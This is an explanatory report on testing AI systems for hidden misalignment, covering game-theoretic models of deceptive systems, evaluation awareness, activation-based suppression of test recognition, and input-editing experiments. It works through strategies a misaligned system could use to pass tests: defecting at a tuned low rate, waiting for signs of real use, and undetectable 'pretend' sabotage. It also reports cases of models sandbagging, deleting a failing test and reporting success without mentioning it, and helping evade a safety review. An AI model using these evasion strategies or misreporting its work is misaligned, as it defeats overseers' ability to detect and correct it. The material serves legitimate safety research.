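All of these methods treat the model's policy as fixed and independent of the tests. A system with its own goals might have a policy adapted to the tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work through this possibility for a coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real uses. On each task, it can comply by writing secure code or defect by inserting a vulnerability. The company thinks the assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and deploys it only if it never defects in the tests.

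If a misaligned assistant defected at a fixed rate of 1%, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The company could then be nearly sure that an assistant with a clean record was aligned.

Now suppose that the assistant can set its own rate. It gains 1 from each defection in real use and nothing from complying or from the tests themselves. It cannot tell a test from real use, so it cannot comply 1,000 times and then start defecting. All it can choose is one probability, p, that applies everywhere. Its expected gain is the chance of passing times the number of later defections:

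(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

| Chance of defecting on each task | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Defections in 10,000 uses if it passes | Expected defections before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 0.3% | 5% | 30 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

The best rate is 1/1,001. A misaligned assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, defects about 10 times. That is within the 3/n limit of 30, which holds for any fixed rate, whether or not the system chose it. But the clean record is much weaker evidence about the assistant's type, lowering the chance that it is misaligned only from 50% to 27%.

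More tests don't change the 37% pass rate, because the assistant responds by defecting less often. With 10,000 tests, its best defection rate would be about 1 in 10,000. It would still pass 37% of the time, and after passing it would defect about once. The extra tests reduce the harm but don't make the misaligned assistant easier to identify.

This result assumes that every defection is worth the same. The company does much worse if the assistant needs only one success, such as finding a single vulnerability through which it can copy itself to another computer. The assistant's best policy is then to defect about once in 4,200 tasks. It passes the tests 79% of the time and, when it passes, succeeds at least once 91% of the time. If there are a million uses instead of 10,000, an assistant following the best policy for that number both passes and succeeds more than 99% of the time.

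Kovařík and colleagues require only that the assistant behave as if it reasoned strategically, not that it calculate any of this. They give the example of weeds that evolved to look like crops because farmers removed the weeds they could recognise.

### The model of Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen

Three of the same researchers had already developed a fuller model. In it, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, give the principal neither wages nor punishments. The principal can only test the system and decide whether to deploy it. The system's type is aligned or misaligned, and the principal knows only the probability of each. Deployment consists of one real task, on which the system takes a good or a bad action:

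| | Good action | Bad action | No deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to the principal and to an aligned system | G | −1 | 0 |
| Payoff to a misaligned system | −1 | R | 0 |

G is the principal's benefit from the good action relative to the harm from the bad one. R is a misaligned system's gain from the bad action relative to its loss from the good one. Chen and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that such a system would rather not be deployed than take the good action.

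Before deciding, the principal runs N tests that look exactly like the real task. The system knows the rules but has imperfect recall, so it cannot tell whether, or how often, it has faced the choice before. A developer can arrange this by starting every copy from the same state. Designers also have other reasons to build such systems. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about unsuitable patients.

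Suppose the principal deploys the system only if it takes the good action in all N tests. An aligned system always takes it. A misaligned system that always took the bad action would never reach deployment and would get 0, while one that always took the good action would reach deployment and get −1. It can do better by randomizing. If it takes the good action with probability γ, its expected payoff is the chance of passing times the value of deployment:

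γ^N × [(1 − γ)R − γ] = γ^N × [R − (R + 1)γ]

Differentiating with respect to γ and setting the result to zero gives

N·R·γ^(N−1) = (N + 1)(R + 1)·γ^N

and dividing both sides by γ^(N−1) gives the best probability:

γ = [N/(N + 1)] × [R/(R + 1)]

With R = 4, this works out as follows:

| Tests | Probability of the good action each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
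| 10 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.79 | About 1 in 13 billion |

Adding tests makes the misaligned system more likely to take the good action on each task, because the task is more likely to be a test. But that probability never exceeds R/(R + 1), which is 0.8 here. At 0.8, deployment is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0 to the system, and at any higher probability its value is negative, so the system does better by failing the tests. It therefore takes the bad action at least a fifth of the time, and a long series of tests will almost certainly expose it.

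With one test, the system is willing to randomize because the good and bad actions have the same average payoff. The task always comes up as a test and has a 40% chance of coming up again as the real one. When the system faces the task, one natural way to assign beliefs gives the test a probability of 1/1.4, or 71%, and the real task 29%. In the test, the good action leads to deployment, which is worth 4 − 5 × 0.4 = 2. In the real task it loses 1, so the average is 0.71 × 2 − 0.29 × 1 = 1.14. The bad action gains nothing in the test and 4 in the real task, which also averages 1.14. Philosophers and economists disagree about how an agent in this position should form beliefs, and some approaches would lead it to abandon a plan it had judged best beforehand. Chen and colleagues assume that the system keeps to its plan.

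### Screening, disciplining and commitment

Testing helps the principal in two ways in this model, which Chen and colleagues call screening and disciplining. In screening, a misaligned system takes the bad action in a test and reveals its type. In disciplining, a misaligned system that reaches deployment undetected still takes the good action some of the time, because it cannot be sure that the task is real.

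The principal breaks even on deploying a misaligned system if the system takes the good action with probability 1/(G + 1). The system will accept taking it with probability up to R/(R + 1). If R is greater than 1/G, both gain from deployment at any probability between these two, so the principal should aim to discipline the system. Otherwise it should aim to screen the system out.

Suppose R = 4, G = 1, and half of all systems are misaligned. A principal who could see each system's type and deployed only aligned ones would get 0.5 on average. Disciplining can give a higher average payoff. The principal announces that it will deploy any system that takes the good action in at least 79% of a very large number of tests. A misaligned system then takes the good action slightly more than 79% of the time, passes almost every time, and behaves the same way on the real task. As the number of tests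 grows and the pass mark rises towards 80%, the principal's payoff from each misaligned system approaches 0.6, and its average payoff across all systems approaches 0.8.

The principal has to commit to this rule in advance, as Holmström's principal has to commit to a pay schedule. A misaligned system that behaves well 79% of the time is worth deploying whatever its test results, so the principal would be tempted to overlook a poor score. A system that expected this would have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment, the principal can never get more than the perfect-screening payoff, which is 0.5 here. Two tests are enough to reach this payoff in the example. The principal deploys the system after two good actions, and one time in five after a good action followed by a bad one. The misaligned system then takes the good action half the time, so deploying it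 gives the principal an average payoff of zero.

Screening doesn't require commitment when R is at most 1/G. No misaligned system is worth deploying in that range, and a bad action in a test proves that the system is misaligned, so the principal has no reason to ignore the result.

Screening can still work when the system notices details that suggest whether it is in a test or in real use, and behaves differently in each case. Chen and colleagues show that enough tests will still almost certainly expose it, provided that every detail it might notice during deployment also appears in tests with some minimum probability. The system must take the bad action after at least one of these details, since otherwise deployment would have negative value for it. With enough tests, that detail appears many times. The argument fails if the detail appears only in real use.

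The principal can also create doubt without affecting the system's memory by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. When screening is the principal's best option, the principal deploys the system if its record is clean after the chosen number of tests. A misaligned system does best to take the bad action immediately, because the first task is as likely to be real as any later one, and waiting only adds the risk of taking the good action on the real task. The principal therefore exposes a misaligned system 99% of the time.

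But if the number chosen is 0, the principal has to deploy an untested system, knowing that a misaligned one will certainly take the bad action. A principal who thought misalignment likely would want to run a test instead. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, tests are useless against a misaligned system of this kind if it remembers them and their number has an upper limit. The system can work out when the last possible test is over and the task must be real. It can behave well until then, so a clean record is no evidence that it is aligned. In the example with R = 4 and G = 1, the principal's best payoff falls to 0, compared with 0.5 under imperfect recall. An AI developer who can run copies with no memory of one another therefore has an advantage over an employer who can only give a worker surprise tests.

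Chen and colleagues say that repeatedly simulating AI systems with altered memories may be unethical if the systems turn out to have welfare, which is a reason not to use this advantage freely.

### Why the chance of passing vanishes in one model but not the other

Both models describe a misaligned system that cannot tell a test from real use, but they differ in the system's payoff from complying once deployed. Kovařík and colleagues set this payoff to 0, the same as no deployment, and their system has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests. Chen and colleagues set it below 0, and their system has almost no chance of passing even 100.

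To compare them, let defection be worth 1, no deployment 0, and compliance u. In Chen and colleagues' model, dividing the misaligned system's payoffs by R gives u = −1/R, or −0.25 when R is 4. The best probability of complying is then the same formula in both models:

γ = [N/(N + 1)] × [1/(1 − u)]

The chance of passing is this number raised to the power N. The first factor contributes [N/(N + 1)]^N, which approaches 1/e, or 37%, as N grows. The second contributes [1/(1 − u)]^N. When u is −0.25, this is 0.8^N, which shrinks by a fifth with every extra test. When u is 0, it is always 1, so the chance of passing approaches 37%. When u is positive, the formula gives a probability above 1 once N is large enough, and the system complies every time.

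For 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, the results are:

| Value of complying, u | Chance of passing | Defections if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Practically zero | About 2,000 |
| −0.001 | 14% | 20 |
| 0 | 37% | 10 |
| 0.001 or more | 100% | None |

The 37% therefore holds only for a system that is indifferent, or very nearly indifferent, between complying and not being deployed. A more hostile system reveals itself, while one that gains even slightly from deployment has too much to lose by defecting. Chen and colleagues prove that when a system gains from deployment, the principal can get the good action every time, or arbitrarily close to every time, with or without commitment and with or without imperfect recall.

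A developer doesn't know u, because it is part of the system's hidden type. A clean record almost rules out u = −0.25 but is no evidence against u = 0.01, although a system with u = 0.01 would behave well for as long as it couldn't tell tests from real use.

### Harm that the evaluator does not recognise

So far, the evaluator has been able to recognize every defection in a test as deliberate. But an aligned assistant also makes mistakes. If it accidentally inserts a vulnerability in one task out of 1,000, it passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, just as often as the strategic assistant. An evaluator who can't tell an accident from sabotage then learns nothing about the assistant's type from whether it passed.

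A misaligned assistant may also be able to do harm that the evaluator does not notice. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action to their model, "pretend", which is the action that best serves the assistant's goals without any risk of detection. For example, the assistant might write code that passes every check but contains a weakness too subtle for the evaluator to find. A misaligned assistant gains less from pretending than from open defection, but more than from complying. Since the evaluator cannot distinguish pretending from complying, a misaligned assistant always pretends or defects and never complies.

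The earlier calculation still applies, with the value of pretending in place of u. If pretending is worth at least a thousandth as much as defection, an assistant that faces 1,000 tests does best to pretend on every task. It is certain to pass, and it then does its lesser harm in all 10,000 uses. If pretending is worth a tenth as much as defection, those uses are worth as much to the assistant as 1,000 open defections, compared with an expected 3.7 when it could only comply or defect. Adding tests makes open defection riskier but has no effect on pretending. Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from their simpler model that enough tests can make the harm from a misaligned system arbitrarily small.

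The test result is equally likely whether the assistant complied or pretended to, so in Holmström's terms it is not a signal of which it did. The 3/n rule has the same limitation, because it bounds only the rate of failures that the evaluator can recognise. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own estimates, which rely on a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful.

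The problem is more serious for some kinds of work than others. Chen and colleagues assume that the principal can judge every test perfectly. They think this is realistic for something like a mathematical proof but doubtful for valuable tasks that involve long-term planning, and they suggest that the most valuable tasks may also be the hardest to judge and simulate. For such tasks, a principal might instead limit what a misaligned system can do. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to restrict an AI adviser's information and discretion to limit the damage from bad advice without having to detect it.

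The sandbagging models in the AI Security Institute's game had, in effect, a "pretend" action, because their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. Running the same questions another thousand times would have produced more such answers.

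## Whether the system can tell a test from real use

A system that can recognise a test doesn't need to disguise what it does during the test, because it can behave well then and differently afterwards. A developer who tests copies of the system can therefore apply the results to real use only if the copies behave in tests as they would in use.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case in which nobody intended to deceive. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid ones that replicated quickly, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except during those episodes.

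### Recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test without saying so, and even if it does say so, it may not change its behaviour.

Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which Claude 3.7 recognises that it is probably being tested, says so, and acts on it. The model had worked out the correct answers to some biology questions, but planned to submit some wrong ones because it had read that a high score would prevent its deployment. It then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers.

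In one test, Claude Mythos Preview recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. A simulated customer asked a credit union's assistant, played by the model, to add a beneficiary to their accounts, then hinted at plans for suicide. The model gently offered crisis-line numbers. Anthropic reports that the model's written reasoning discussed the customer as a person in possible distress, while descriptions of its activations mentioned a safety test and a rubric. A real customer should get the same reply, so the recognition may not have changed the model's response.

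Knowing that someone will check the work doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In training, the same model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions of its activations mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Anthropic calls this grader awareness, but did not check whether it influenced the model's behaviour.

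### Signs of a test and signs of real use

A misaligned system that could always tell a test from real use could comply in every test and defect in every real use. Its test results would show what it was able to do but would not help predict its behaviour in real use. Kovařík and colleagues also analyse a system that can only sometimes tell. In their "smoking gun" model, each task contains either a conclusive sign or no clue. Q_test is the chance that a test contains a sign that it is a test, and Q_deploy is the chance that a real use contains a sign that it is real. As before, the system has no memory of earlier tasks.

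A misaligned system does best to comply when it sees the sign of a test and to defect when it sees the sign of real use. It still has to choose a probability, d, of defecting when it sees no sign. With the coding assistant's 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, and with compliance worth the same to it as no deployment, its expected gain is

[1 − (1 − Q_test)d]^1,000 × 10,000 × [Q_deploy + (1 − Q_deploy)d]

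The first part is the chance of passing, and the rest is the number of defections after passing. The best choice of d gives these results:

| Tests with a sign | Real uses with a sign | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Defections in 10,000 uses if it passes | Defections if it has to pass 10,000 tests instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | None | 37% | 1,000 | 100 |
| None | 1% | 100% | 100 | 100 |

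In the last row, the system complies whenever it sees no sign that a task is real. It always passes, so its clean record is no evidence of its type, however many tests are added. It then defects in the 1% of uses that are clearly real, for an expected total of 100 defections. If it also defected in one in 1,000 of the tasks without a sign, it would gain about 10 more defections after passing, but it would pass only 37% of the time, so its expected total would fall to about 40. Adding tests makes waiting for a sign the best policy even when signs are rarer. With 1,000 tests, waiting is best if about one real use in 1,000 contains a sign, and with 10,000 tests, one in 10,000 is enough.

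The middle row looks worse for the developer, since the system recognises 99% of the tests. Only about 10 of the 1,000 can catch it, so it can risk defecting in a tenth of the tasks where it sees no sign of a test. But the developer can make up for the recognised tests by running more. If the system recognised 99.95% of tests, it would miss one in 2,000 on average, and it would defect whenever it saw no sign of a test. It would then pass 1,000 tests 61% of the time and 2,000 tests 37% of the time, so running more tests still improves the chance of catching it.

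A more hostile system gains less by waiting. If it loses 0.25 each time it complies in real use, then over 100 uses, defecting once gains it 1 and complying in the other 99 loses it almost 25. Such a system would wait only if more than a fifth of real uses contained a sign that they were real. For a less hostile system, a single feature of real use that no test includes, such as access to a live payment system, can weaken the evidence more than many unconvincing tests.

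### Measuring recognition that a model does not state

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions being in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives rates from behavioural audits, in which another AI system invents situations and plays the user. The rate was 10% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. For Claude Opus 4.7, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports less than 1%, and *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that the next model mentioned it more often. A low rate is not very reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used probes and steering to study this unspoken recognition in open-weight models, and found that most of them almost never mentioned being in a test.

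Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for unspoken awareness of being tested, using the part of a natural-language autoencoder that describes activations in words. The researchers first removed scenarios that told the model it was in a test. They then generated a description of the activation just before each of the model's replies, and another language model judged whether the description mentioned an evaluation. Awareness appeared in 7.6% of replies, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Across whole conversations, 71.3% showed no unspoken awareness. In real coding sessions inside Anthropic, the researchers found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 replies, or 0.3%.

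The comparison shows that the describer does not mention tests indiscriminately. But the audits involved threats of shutdown, illegal purchases and other subjects that seldom come up in a coding session. A describer that guessed from the subject matter would also mention tests much more often in the audits, whether or not the model had recognised one.

The rate also depends on the counting rule. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a contrived blackmail scenario, it applied an activation oracle to 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the oracle's answer for any one token suggested it. The resulting rates were very high. Under this rule, an oracle that wrongly reported awareness at 2% of tokens, independently, would flag 64% of transcripts even if the model showed no awareness of being tested.

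For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures on the same audits: descriptions of activations at 300 tokens per transcript, a set of probes, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely it was that the conversation was a test. All three showed high awareness and gave higher scores to scenarios that another model had rated more suspicious, but they agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed awareness. On audits built from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those for actual use, while the descriptions and the follow-up question still indicated much more awareness. The measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be unreliable. Anthropic acknowledges that the follow-up question can also create the suspicion it is meant to measure.

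### Suppressing the recognition

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers can weaken that recognition and run the tests again. Anthropic's method for Opus 4.6 starts with pairs of prompts. One prompt might state that the assistant is being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other that it is having a conversation. Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gives a direction for "test". The researchers then subtract a little of this direction from the model's activations while it runs, since subtracting too much makes the output incoherent. As a control, they do the same with directions that should be irrelevant, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

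| Model | Directions whose suppression clearly increased misaligned behaviour | What increased most | What stayed low or changed little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | One of four | Cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions | Blackmail, research sabotage, flattery |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | All three | Cooperation with misuse | Power-seeking, self-preservation, serious deception |
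| Mythos 5 | One of three | Accepting claims of authority that the model could not check; bypassing approval steps | Self-preservation, power-seeking, help with weapons |

The increases were moderate. Opus 4.6 with its awareness suppressed still behaved better than an unmodified Sonnet 4.5, and the early Mythos Preview still behaved better than an unmodified Opus 4.6. Suppression made no significant difference to Opus 4.6's scores on biology questions, so the researchers found no sign that it was sandbagging on those questions.

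The result for Opus 4.7 was more worrying. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the draft alignment section of the Opus 4.7 system card. According to the review, as quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, one of the concerns that received the most attention inside the company was that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than in recent earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved the matter before release, according to longform.social.

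The table doesn't show whether newer models depend more or less on recognising tests. The researchers used different directions and scenarios for each model, and they suppressed awareness in Mythos 5 at a tenth of the strength they used for the other two.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. Bharadwaj describes a study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute of two open-weight models, OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1, trained on the same data. The newer model mentioned being in a test more often, and the study concluded that such mentions inflate measured safety. But Jonnalagadda (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted or removed sentences about being tested partway through the reasoning of open-weight models and found only limited effects on behaviour. The two results may be compatible, because deleting a sentence about being tested does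 not necessarily remove the model's recognition of the test from its activations.

### What the extra misbehaviour means

If a model misbehaves more once researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, it may have been behaving well because it knew it was in a test, or the intervention may have changed something else. The Goodfire study found that the direction contrasting testing with conversation may also make a model more conversational and friendly, and Anthropic has seen the same in some of its own experiments. Only this direction clearly affected Opus 4.6. It most increased the model's cooperation with people making harmful requests, as one might expect if the model had become more eager to please.

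The control directions rule out some, but not all, of these side effects. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the controls changed misaligned behaviour by "comparable or smaller" amounts than the one direction with a clear effect did. Only that direction also clearly reduced how often the model mentioned being in a test. It came from prompts about agents that behave differently when watched, so it may represent caution or dishonesty as well as awareness.

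The experiments could also understate the effect of awareness. In the blackmail scenario, suppression almost eliminated Opus 4.6's mentions of being in a test, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. This remaining awareness may partly explain why the model did not blackmail anyone.

Even if suppression removed only the model's awareness of being tested, an increase in misbehaviour would not prove that the model had been hiding a goal. Anthropic suggests that asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse. In one audit of Mythos Preview, a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace received a request to buy weapons-grade uranium. A model might refuse such a request partly because it seems staged, but a real one could seem staged too. If so, the model would also refuse in real use, and the test would be accurate.

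Where suppressing Mythos 5's awareness of being tested had the largest effects, the model often still identified the problem in its reasoning, but then went ahead or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic infers that the awareness may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. This pattern would fit a model that has learned that evaluators reward caution. In another test, Mythos 5 saw a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. It considered what the "correct" behaviour for the evaluation would be, then decided to report the problem without intervening. A model that behaves well to please an evaluator is less dangerous than one waiting to pursue a secret goal, but its test results overstate how careful it will be with real patients.

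A system with a secret goal of gaining influence should seek power or resist shutdown more often when it no longer recognises that it is being tested. Both behaviours remained rare in Mythos 5 under suppression, and changed little in the early Mythos Preview. The reported increase in deception by Opus 4.7 fits a strategic explanation better, although a system can deceive a user to finish a task without having a long-term plan.

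Behaviour can also differ between tests and use for reasons that have little to do with awareness. In some training tasks, Mythos 5 tended to praise its own conduct and declare that it had followed the instructions. Suppressing grader awareness reduced these habits. So did rewriting the tasks to look more like real use, but that reduced grader awareness only modestly, so other features of the tasks must contribute. The digital organisms are an extreme case, since they behaved differently in tests without recognising them in any ordinary sense.

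### Correcting the results from copies

If all 1,000 copies of a system behave well in a test, a developer without access to activations cannot tell whether they recognised the test. Access lets the developer exclude the runs that show awareness of the test. If 29% of the 1,000 runs show it, about 710 remain, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.42% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%.

This correction is small, but it assumes that the remaining tests represent real use as accurately as the full set did. Mythos Preview was especially likely to recognise tests of self-preservation and of high-stakes, highly autonomous work, so discarding the tests it recognised would remove much of the evidence about situations where misbehaviour would do the most harm. It may also be impossible to make some of these tests convincing. Anthropic points out that the model might also mistake a real emergency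 for a test, in which case its awareness during tests would matter less, but the company has no reliable source of comparable high-stakes transcripts from real use.

The developer can keep these tests and rerun them with the system's awareness of being tested suppressed, which no employer can do with a worker who has noticed the inspector. But this method could miss the kind of system described in the smoking-gun model, one that complies unless it detects a sign of real use. If suppression only removes the sign of a test, such a system will still comply. To expose it, the developer would have to make it take the test for real use. Subtracting the "test" direction may partly do this, because it moves the activations towards those for the prompt about an ordinary conversation, but nobody has shown that the effect is large enough.

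The measurements of awareness have the same gap, because they detect when the model believes it is being tested but not when it believes it is in real use. In real coding sessions, 99.7% of replies had no detected unspoken awareness of a test, but the model could either have not considered the question or have been certain it was in real use. The developer would need to measure that certainty separately, and then compare how the model behaves when it is certain with how it behaves when it is not.

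Records of real use provide a partial check. Anthropic reports that earlier models have behaved in deployment broadly as it expected from prior tests, and considers it unlikely, though possible, that this would change dramatically between models as similar as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Such records are evidence against a system that misbehaves in 1% of real uses in ways the developer would notice, but much weaker evidence against one that misbehaves only when a rarer opportunity arises.

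Some of the checks are also less independent than they look. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the AI systems evaluating that model come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Mythos 5 itself conducted the audits in which Anthropic compared the measures of awareness, and the describer for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 was a model derived from the one under study. If these models share a blind spot about what makes a situation look real, the developer could conclude that a test was convincing when the model under study had recognised it as a test.

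## Changing the input to find out why the system acted

Nobody can erase a recruiter's memory of a rejected applicant, change the name on the résumé and ask again, so researchers who study hiring discrimination spread the experiment over many recruiters. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, which they randomly assigned white-sounding or African-American-sounding names. They sent about 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 advertisements between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Random assignment made qualifications about equal in the two groups, but the résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

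This result is an average. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* puts the callback rate at about 10% for résumés with white names and 6.7% for those with African-American names. Of 100 résumés with African-American names, about 93 get no callback, and if no employer favoured those names, only about three of the 93 would have got one under a white name. The experiment shows that names matter in this market, but it doesn't identify which employers would have answered differently or establish their motives. NBER mentions both prejudice and a belief that race signals lower productivity.

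*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that people accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons and, psychological research suggests, often don't know them. When software screens the applicants, an expert can run it on an application, change one feature of the applicant and run it again to see whether the decision changes. This works even though nobody can tell what a complex program will do just by reading its code, but only if the firm has kept the program. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to require firms to store it, along with its training data.

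Their example is a real estate company that hires few women and says it values work experience, which the plaintiff calls a pretext. If managers made the decisions, a court might never find out whether it was. If software made them, experts could compare how it treats otherwise similar applicants of different genders. Even if they found no difference, they might still discover that the company trained the software to predict sales in an employee's first year, which disadvantages women, and that predicting sales over two years would not. The disparity would then come from an objective that people chose before the screening rule existed, and changing the input to that rule would not reveal it.

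### Thirty answers before the edit and thirty after

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single run before a change and another after it prove little. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, compare rates instead. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, works as follows:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
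2. A second model, the investigator, reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. The investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, one at a time. After each edit, the model under study answers another 30 times, and a third model applies the fixed question to every answer.
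4. A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a small function. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by an input called "max", rounds down and adds an input called "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

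| Change to the prompt | Share of answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both inputs "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% |
| Add a comment explaining what each input does | 73% |

The names suggest the limits of a range, and together they lead Gemma to write a summary that contradicts its correct arithmetic a few lines earlier. The last three edits tested other explanations. The surrounding code made no difference, and reluctance to point out bugs could not be the main cause, because the mistake was still common when the user asked for bugs.

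With only 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, some differences are due to chance. If the true rate is 50% both times, the difference between the measured rates has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as effective only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if it moves by at most 15.

Some of the behaviours investigated would look like misconduct in a log. One model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Another model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions required a reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing. The principal would have seen the invented name in the log, but only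 editing the instructions revealed that the principal's own rule had prevented the honest reply.

A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the models that run it, including 96 cents for the experiments. A version with fewer edits and only 10 answers per edit costs about 90 cents. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study. No step requires access to activations.

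### Whether activations reveal the same causes

Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments to test three tools that read activations. A language model acting as a predictor received a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could first consult one of the tools up to five times. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling effective edits from ineffective ones:

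| Predictor | Transcript only | With an activation oracle | With a natural-language autoencoder | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The table covers 1,294 claims about Gemma, and the tools did not help with a second model either. They still did not help when predictors could consult them ten times instead of five, or after an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to improve each tool's prompts and settings.

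The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but didn't say that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues checked this for the natural-language autoencoder. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, its descriptions stated the cause for only three (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of the edits that didn't change the behaviour, and they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

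The descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. When a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. In another case the descriptions helped. Gemma had misinterpreted a fragment of code, and the descriptions repeated this mistake at every word without referring to the surrounding program. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the explanation and would give it for the fragment alone.

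Developers can read a model's activations for evidence of what it represents while it acts, but they cannot assume that a concept they find there explains the behaviour. A coding agent may represent the deadline, the user's impatience and the failing test at the same time, while only one of them affects what it does. To test whether the behaviour depends on a feature of the input, developers can edit that feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

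Despite this result, the tools have helped auditors find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that these are easier to find because a planted goal shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so the auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The causes of the natural behaviours were in the prompt, among many other things that the model also represented. A goal acquired in ordinary training would also be absent from the prompt, although it might leave fainter traces. The test excluded steering and other changes to activations, which come close to running the experiment itself. It also covered only behaviours that a clean edit could explain, whereas developers most need the tools where no such edit exists. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones.

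They also doubt that the tools are needed to suggest causes. Descriptions of activations had led researchers to the badly translated training examples that made a version of Claude answer English questions in Russian. Given only an account of the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 guessed this cause first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 included it in its first three guesses in 6 of 10. The researchers could probably have found the cause without the activations, although the descriptions gave them a reason to check it first.

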